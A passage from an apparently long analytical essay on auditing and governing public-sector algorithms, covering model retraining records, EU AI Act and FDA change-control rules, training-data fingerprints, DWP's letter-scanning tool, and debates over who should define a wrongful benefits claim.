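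The tribunal in Hurfurt's case likewise thought that keeping DWP within data protection law was a job for the ICO and the National Audit Office more than for freedom of information requests. That argument is stronger if someone inspects the updates. Without naming any inputs, an inspector could publish which of the seven items it had seen, whether it had run both versions itself, and how many flags had changed in each group.

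Parliament can press DWP to disclose more. DWP agreed to publish analysis of bias in its automated systems after the Public Accounts Committee criticised it, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. Outside checks would be easier to start with the model that DWP is now testing to choose Universal Credit claims for review, which IBTimes UK reported in November 2026. DWP could give an inspector a copy of the first version before making any updates, so that the inspector would not have to reconstruct earlier changes.

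### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has unusually detailed rules on changes to systems in use. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in policing and in deciding who gets public benefits. They do not bind British government departments. Four articles matter most for retraining:

| Article | What it requires | What an auditor could still lack |
|---|---|---|
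| 12, on logging | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify a substantial modification | Copies of the training sets, because a log of events is not a copy of the data |
| 15, on accuracy | If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Clear coverage of a model that staff freeze and replace each year, as Rotterdam did |
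| 43, on conformity | A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes planned and documented at the first assessment do not count | An independent view, because in most public-sector uses the provider assesses its own system |
| 72, on monitoring | The provider must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | A public comparison of the old and new versions |

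The "provider" is whoever develops the system or has it developed under its own name, so an agency that builds its own model has these duties itself. Regulators will be able to demand the technical documentation and the training data. The Act relies largely on closed inspection, so the public will see much less than regulators do.

None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to write down how providers can comply. Those standards could settle questions such as how long to keep an old model.

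Older systems may have even longer to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless a significant change in a system's design made the duties apply sooner. This gives an agency a reason to describe an update as minor, and an outsider would need the audit trail to dispute that.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. An agency that uses "high-impact" AI must test it before use, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, including for changes to the system or its data. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum does not specifically require agencies to keep old training sets or publish a comparison of versions. It also does not bind state governments, so it does not cover the systems that Michigan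 and Nevada use to find errors in food aid.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closer to requiring the first item on the list. Federal departments that buy proprietary software for automated decisions must keep the right to access and test it, including earlier released versions. They must also publish an impact assessment before launching a system and update it when the system's functions or scope change. Retraining the same model on newer cases might not change its functions or scope, even if it led the model to flag different people. The directive does not cover city or provincial police, who run many of Canada's predictive tools.

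### Approving changes before they happen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same problem with medical software. A program that reads scans may improve with more data, but a full review of every update would be slow. Since 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

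A benefits agency could adapt this with a plan that might allow staff to retrain the model once a year on randomly checked claims, using the same definition of a wrong claim. They could install the new version only if the share of correct claims it flags rose by no more than half a percentage point in any large group. The new version in the example above would fail because that share rises from 2.1% to 8.4% for self-employed people, even though overall accuracy is unchanged. Changing the definition would fall outside the plan and need separate approval.

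Article 43 of the AI Act similarly exempts changes that the provider planned at the start. However, the FDA reviews the plan, whereas most European public-sector providers will assess their own. The FDA can also keep an unsafe device off the market, and a benefits model would need an approving body with comparable power.

The medical comparison is limited because a company can often check its software's reading of a scan against a biopsy, but an agency has nothing as good for deciding whether a friend's payment to Dana was income. If the original label is poor, an approved plan would let the agency repeat the mistake every year without breaking any rule.

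### Proving which data went into a model

Reproducible training lets an inspector check that a given set of data produced a given model. The agency records the data, code, software versions, settings and random starting numbers, and the inspector runs the training again. With the fairly small models that many agencies use, the result can match exactly. Large neural networks are harder to reproduce, because specialised chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. The inspector then has to decide how close a match to accept.

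Cryptographic commitments protect against later tampering. A hash function is a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing one entry in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Suppose the agency publishes the fingerprint of its training set on the day it installs a new model. Two years later it gives the file to an inspector, who recalculates the fingerprint. If somebody has changed Dana's label from 1 to 0, the fingerprints will not match. The published fingerprint need not reveal anything about Dana if the agency adds a long, secret random number to the file before calculating it. Without that number, an outsider could guess the contents of a small file and check each guess against the fingerprint.

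The agency could do the same for its code and model. If it put the model's fingerprint in each case file, it could later prove which version had scored Dana's claim without disclosing how the model works. Cryptographers have also developed proofs that a committed model came from committed data by a stated method, without revealing either. These proofs take a lot of computing for large models.

All of these methods check that the agency followed the procedure it described, but they cannot show that the label was right. If an official wrongly refused Dana's claim, her row contains a 1. The agency can commit to that row, train on it reproducibly and pass every test without the inspector learning whether the café owner was repaying a loan. A fingerprint also would not expose cases that the agency left out before calculating it, such as refusals that claimants overturned on appeal. To find those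 faults, the inspector would have to check a sample of claims against the bank statements.

### When a supplier or a complaint changes the system

Language models make changes harder to audit because staff can change what a system flags without training anything. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. One looks for people who may need urgent help, for example because of suicidal thoughts or domestic abuse, and the other sorts the remaining post by subject. Developers, mainly from the consultancy Accenture, built them under DWP's project managers.

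Both tools use BART, a language model that Facebook's researchers published. It can calculate how strongly a letter implies a short statement, such as "this letter is about financial hardship". If the result is above a threshold, the tool applies that theme to the letter. DWP's developers adjusted the wording of the themes as well as the thresholds. Replacing "financial hardship" with "unable to pay for food" could change who gets help, even though the model would be the same.

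DWP gives the model version as "N/A", but it names the published model elsewhere in the record, so an outsider could download a copy. That copy would not include DWP's wording and thresholds, and an auditor would need those for every date they changed.

Before launch, the developers tested the model on at least 15 artificial documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and made sure it handled them all without failure. Fifteen successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 18%, even if the artificial documents closely resemble real ones. After launch, DWP had people review the results every day and refined the thresholds, a sensible precaution after so little testing.

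Suppliers can also change a model without telling the agency. DWP is fairly well protected because it runs its tools on a system with no internet connection, so the publisher cannot quietly replace the model. An agency that sends its text to a model on a supplier's own service is more exposed. This might be true of Michigan's food aid tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, depending on the contract. Such an agency can ask for a fixed version and run the same few hundred test cases every week. If the answers shift by more than their usual random variation and the agency has changed nothing, the supplier has probably changed the model. The agency also needs to store the original answers, because nobody outside the company may be able to run a model again once the supplier withdraws it.

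DWP says it keeps improving the scanner in response to feedback from the people who use it. This deployment feedback can suffer from selective labels. An analytics team checks the daily list of people who may be vulnerable before passing it on, so it will notice false alarms. But the people the scanner missed will go unnoticed unless someone regularly reads the letters it did not flag.

Suppose 250 of the day's 25,000 letters come from people at risk. At first the scanner flags 600 letters, including 200 of those 250, so one flag in three is right. Staff complain about the false alarms, and the developers raise the threshold. The scanner now flags 200 letters, including 150 from people at risk, so three flags in four are right. DWP reports that precision improved after it adjusted the thresholds. In this example precision would more than double, but the number of people missed would also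 double, from 50 to 100 a day. A random sample of 500 unflagged letters would contain only about two from people at risk, so staff would have to keep sampling for weeks to be sure of a change.

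## Who should have the authority to define a bad outcome?

An audit trail can show who approved a new definition of a wrong claim, but not whether that person should have had the power to do so. At Dana's agency, somebody must decide whether an undeclared loan repayment makes a claim wrong, and how many honest claimants officials may check to find one wrong claim. Ministers, officials, claimants, judges and statisticians can all argue for a say in these decisions.

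### Lawmakers and ministers

Checking 156 honest people to find 44 wrong claims is a political choice, and voters can remove the politicians who make it. Lawmakers can also weigh claimants' needs against those of everyone else who depends on public money, which a benefits agency has no authority to do. If lawmakers don't make the choice, a supplier may end up making it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warn in *Against Predictive Optimization* that agencies buying decision systems often don't notice that they are "delegating policy making to the developers".

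Lawmakers affect who gets hurt even when they don't change the definition of a bad outcome, because they set the budget. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines agencies that rank people by need and help those at the top first. Suppose 100 people from the north of a city and 100 from the south need housing, and the high-need category contains 80 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners. With 150 homes, the city houses everyone in that category and half of the rest, which makes 90 northerners and 60 southerners. With 50 homes, it houses half of the high-need category, which makes 40 northerners and 10 southerners. The gap is 30 people in both cases, but with the same ranking, northerners are 1.5 times as likely as southerners to get a home when there are 150 homes and four times as likely when there are 50.

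Ministers have a conflict of interest because they gain from certain figures. A minister who promised to cut fraud looks better when officials find more of it, and worse when they find the department's own mistakes. Elections also protect small groups poorly. In Michigan, for example, the roughly 44,000 false findings that nobody had contested involved less than 1% of the state's population.

Defenders of political control can reply that a minister's stake in the figures is a reason to let someone else count them, and that officials and suppliers have interests too. That seems right, but it doesn't help a minority whose hardship the majority is willing to accept.

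### The officials who handle the cases

A statute may use the word "income" without defining it. Officials who read bank statements discover that some deposits are friends repaying loans, and an agency can add a menu entry much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Some choices are also too technical for most legislators ever to consider. For example, when Amsterdam built Smart Check, its staff chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

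The officials who define failure usually also judge whether it happened. DWP's employees do both when they refuse a flagged request. Hiding the risk score or adding a second official helps only if the rule they follow is sound.

Officials may also agree with each other less than they think. When employees of an American food charity wrote down how they chose who should get donations, they discovered that some favoured large organisations and others medium-sized ones, even though they had all been following the same mission statement.

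### When affected people set the objective

That exercise was part of the best-documented attempt to let the people affected by an algorithm decide what it should aim for. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a small model of their own views, by writing rules or by repeatedly choosing between two possible recipients. For every donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients and the software combines the rankings.

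It does so with the Borda rule, which gives candidates more points the higher voters rank them. With three candidates, a first place earns two points and a second place one. The staff held 46 of every 100 votes, a split based on the participants' own input. Suppose the staff rank the candidates A, B, C, another 30 votes go B, A, C, and the last 24 go C, B, A. B wins with 130 points to A's 122, though only 30 votes rank it first. If the staff held 56 votes and the other two groups' shares shrank in proportion, A would win by 136 to 124, so whoever divides up the votes also has a good deal of authority.

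Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm, with 23 people's models, on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made:

| Result | Staff | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal shares, 100 means one takes everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

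Food would have gone to more organisations and poorer areas, with shorter drives. It is less clear that participation was the reason. The staff had unintentionally favoured a few recipients, partly because they remembered the ones they had used recently. Any consistent algorithm might have fixed that, and the test did not include one that the staff had designed alone.

People's priorities also depended on how the researchers asked. One manager gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time and the date of the last donation when she compared pairs that reminded her of real deliveries. An agency that consults claimants could get either kind of answer, depending on the questionnaire.

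The people who eat the food, the group closest to Dana's position, did not take part because recipient organisations often had no reliable way to contact them. The participants all wanted roughly the same thing, which may not be true of claimants and fraud investigators. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the method where opinions are polarised.

It is unclear whether the charity kept the result. The researchers planned to try the algorithm in daily use. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge describes Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that grew out of 412 Food Rescue. The platform suggests recipients based partly on how long ago they last received a donation, and staff make the decision. Sites that used to receive the fewest deliveries now get twice as many. This is close to what the participants wanted, but Ridge's description doesn't include voting models, so the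 charity may have kept the goal but not the method.

Few projects give participants much control over a model. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects in which affected people or front-line workers could influence an AI system. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they took part in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. Mushkani classed just three projects as co-governance. The catalogue relies on public documents found mainly through English and German searches, so it is not a complete count. It also doesn't show whether agencies did what participants asked. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations that lead to nothing may cause "participation fatigue".

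### Who speaks for the people affected?

Affected people do not all want the same thing. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about an algorithm that predicts crime but that no police force had deployed. Its developers had reported that arrests rose with crime in wealthy areas, while in poor areas they fell without a matching fall in crime. The interviewees drew very different conclusions from this kind of bias:

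| Who | What they thought was wrong | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Several researchers and police officers | Police were in the wrong places | A better distribution of patrols |
| A police officer | Nothing, because patrols follow the data | More policing, with better technology |
| A community worker affected by the justice system | The tool can never be neutral | No use of the tool at all |
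| Researchers working with victims of police violence | Police records hide misconduct | Independent data about the police |
| Community organisations | Segregation and lack of investment | Money for neighbourhoods and alternatives to police |

Several interviewees also claimed to know what residents wanted. One officer said that the "silent majority" in Black and Brown neighbourhoods wanted the police there. A community worker said that older Black residents asked for more police because it was "the only tool they know". Only two of the 18 interviewees were classed as affected by the criminal justice system.

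Ziosi and Pruss want communities affected by imprisonment to have priority. These communities are harmed when police stop or arrest someone without good reason. But a resident whose home is burgled because the patrol went elsewhere is also harmed by the system's errors. False positives and false negatives often hurt different people, so choosing who defines a bad outcome can amount to choosing which error counts more.

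Some studies use representatives instead. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) included municipal ombudsmen and civil society groups because they protect citizens from harm by public services. They know how agencies work and are easy to find, but they mostly hear from people who complain. An agency could instead draw a paid panel by lot from everyone it had recently checked, and add some people it had not checked. Nobody could choose this panel for its opinions, though the disagreement would remain.

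### Courts and rights law

Courts matter most when a majority is content with someone else's hardship. A judge must hear a single claimant with no political support, and can strike down a rule that suits everybody else.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) recounts how an American state used an algorithm called RUGS to set hours of home care. RUGS cut the hours of people with chronic disabilities, including one person to whom nobody could explain the cut. A state court invalidated the algorithm after a three-year campaign by affected people, lawyers and journalists, which state officials resisted.

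Gilman argues that such delays are built into American law. Hearings deal with one person at a time, and remedies come years after the harm. Discrimination law generally requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an algorithm. Constitutional rights to a fair procedure bind the government, but private companies now run much of the fraud detection.

One judgment can protect people who never sued, if it concerns the agency's rule and the agency obeys it. The court order against ICE's New York office covered nearly everyone the office arrested. The Dutch courts, however, spent years upholding the rule that harmed parents. Even a fast, independent court could not fully define a bad outcome. A judge can rule that averaging someone's income is unlawful, but the law rarely specifies whether missing a wrong claim is four or 19 times as bad as a needless check.

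### Statisticians and auditors

An independent statistician is well suited to draw the random sample and check the labels because she has made no promise about fraud and earns nothing from a refusal. When the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police crime figures, it did not need the agreement of the forces that had recorded them.

The statistician is unelected, though, and measurement involves choices about what matters, such as whether an overpayment of 10 pence makes a claim wrong, or whether to count families who should have received help but did not. She can avoid making these choices alone by publishing results under several definitions. Lawmakers then have to pick one in public, knowing how the figures would look under the others. She still depends on lawmakers for funding, as the cuts to the IRS's random audits show.

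### The case against predicting at all

All these answers assume that somebody should set a target for the model. Wang and colleagues challenge that assumption for predictive optimization, their term for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution acts on the prediction. They argue that designers of these systems replace a debate about competing goals with one target, then look for the rule that best predicts it. The resulting policy seems objective and hides the choices behind it.

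They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will drop out because she is moving away gains little from extra help |
| The target is not what people care about | Arrests stand in for crime |
| The training data do not match the place of use | A bail tool overstated risk in areas where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
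| Some events are hard to predict | Lay people did as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts |
| Errors fall unequally | If groups reoffend at different rates, well-calibrated scores cannot give them equal false positive rates |
| People need a way to contest decisions | Explanations and reviews use up the time that automation was meant to save |
| People respond to the score | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young |

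The researchers compiled 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of them, including COMPAS and the Allegheny child protection tool. They found some evidence for every objection in every case. Of the 56 pairings of an objection with a case, 34 rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, but for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool the evidence is concrete in 12 of 14. Finding evidence for every pairing is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers drew the objections from past controversies and chose consequential, documented systems.

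Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and agencies should have to justify a predictive optimization system before using it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards, and they offer 27 questions for this purpose. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote more mildly that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

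The argument covers less of government than its title might suggest. It leaves out forecasts about places, like PredPol's, and fixed rules, like those behind Robodebt. It also leaves out models that copy officials' past judgements, which arguably include DWP's advances model, and the IRS's models, which look for errors already in a tax return rather than predict the future. DWP's forecast of which parents will miss a payment fits the definition much better.

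### Human judgement has the same faults

One objection is that people do the same things, and less consistently. A judge deciding on bail also predicts the future from patchy experience, without writing down a target that anyone could criticise. In the New York bail data, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime with about half as much extra jailing if they had followed predicted risk. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's officials were biased before the city had a model, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

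Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but argue that people can debate values while they decide, whereas a model applies one definition to everybody. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. Someone therefore has to compare each system with its alternatives rather than rely on the general objection alone.

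One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, which picks at random among people who meet a minimum standard. They suggest it for scarce goods such as college places, but it could also be used for benefit checks. At a threshold of 0.20, the model at Dana's agency flagged 80 of 1,000 claims and found 34 of the 50 wrong ones. Picking 80 at random would find about four and would mean checking 76 honest people instead of 46, but nobody would face a higher chance of a check because of their address or family. I would be surprised if many finance ministries accepted that trade-off, but the model's accuracy does not settle whether they should.

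Later work moves the argument towards such comparisons. A working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), whose provisional author list includes all four critics, is about systems designed to solve prediction problems. Moon and Guha conclude from it that researchers should judge algorithms as policy interventions, under the conditions in which agencies use them.

### A ban written by lawmakers

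Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act forbids AI systems that assess or predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The law firm Freshfields says the aim is to judge people on their actual behaviour. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The European ban goes further than Wang and colleagues in one respect. Much of their case depends on predictions being poor or aimed at the wrong thing, so it might not apply to a much better tool. The ban would apply even to a perfectly accurate tool, because the bad outcome it addresses is treating someone as a criminal for what a profile suggests.

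The ban is narrow in other respects. It does not prohibit all crime forecasting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses, and its scope depends largely on the word "solely". It would clearly cover a score based on a man's age, address and personality, but the same software might be lawful if police had also found stolen goods in his car. The European Commission's guidelines help with such cases but are not binding. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

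Even with a ban, somebody has to decide which predictions to forbid, so the question of authority remains. Here lawmakers decided, and they could also repeal the ban.

### Dividing the authority

A government could split the job among these groups, since each is suited to a different part of it. Parliament might define a wrong claim and say how many needless checks it will accept for each wrong claim found. A statistics office would check a random sample of decisions, including refusals. A third body, perhaps an ombudsman with a panel of claimants, could stop an update that broke the agreed limits. The people who gain from a finding would then not be the ones checking it.

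Existing arrangements show where such a plan could fail. In SNAP, one body sets the measure and another checks it, but careful checking doesn't help the families whom the payment error rate leaves out. Robodebt continued for years even though Australia had a separate tribunal and ombudsman. Separate bodies need the right to see the evidence, and at least one needs the power to stop the system.

Stopping an update also has a downside, because the old model stays in use. Suppose nine updates in ten are good and each spares 50 honest people a month from a needless check. The tenth is bad, adds 200 needless checks a month and goes unnoticed for a year. If a review takes three months, delaying the good updates causes an average of 135 needless checks per update (0.9 × 50 × 3). If the reviewers catch half of the bad updates, they prevent an average of 120 (0.1 × 0.5 × 200 × 12), slightly fewer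 than the delay causes. A one-month review would cause only 45 and would be well worth doing.

The evidence for divided authority is mostly indirect and comes from failures where one body had too much control or another had too little. A government could test divided authority directly by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its local offices. Independent reviewers who did not know which offices had changed would re-examine refusals from both halves, including those that nobody had appealed. To detect a fall in wrongful refusals from 30% to 20%, they would need about 300 refusals from each half, and more if a few offices supplied most of them. They should also examine accepted claims, because an office could avoid wrongful refusals by accepting every claim.

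The time taken to correct a mistake would be another useful measure. If a stop power works, corrections should take closer to HMRC's three months than to Robodebt's five years.

Even this trial needs a definition of a wrongful refusal, and the bodies involved might disagree about it. They could agree on several definitions before the trial starts and report the results under each. If divided authority did better under all of them, the disagreement would not matter much. If divided authority reduced wrongful refusals but let through more overpayments, somebody would still have to decide which kind of error was worse.
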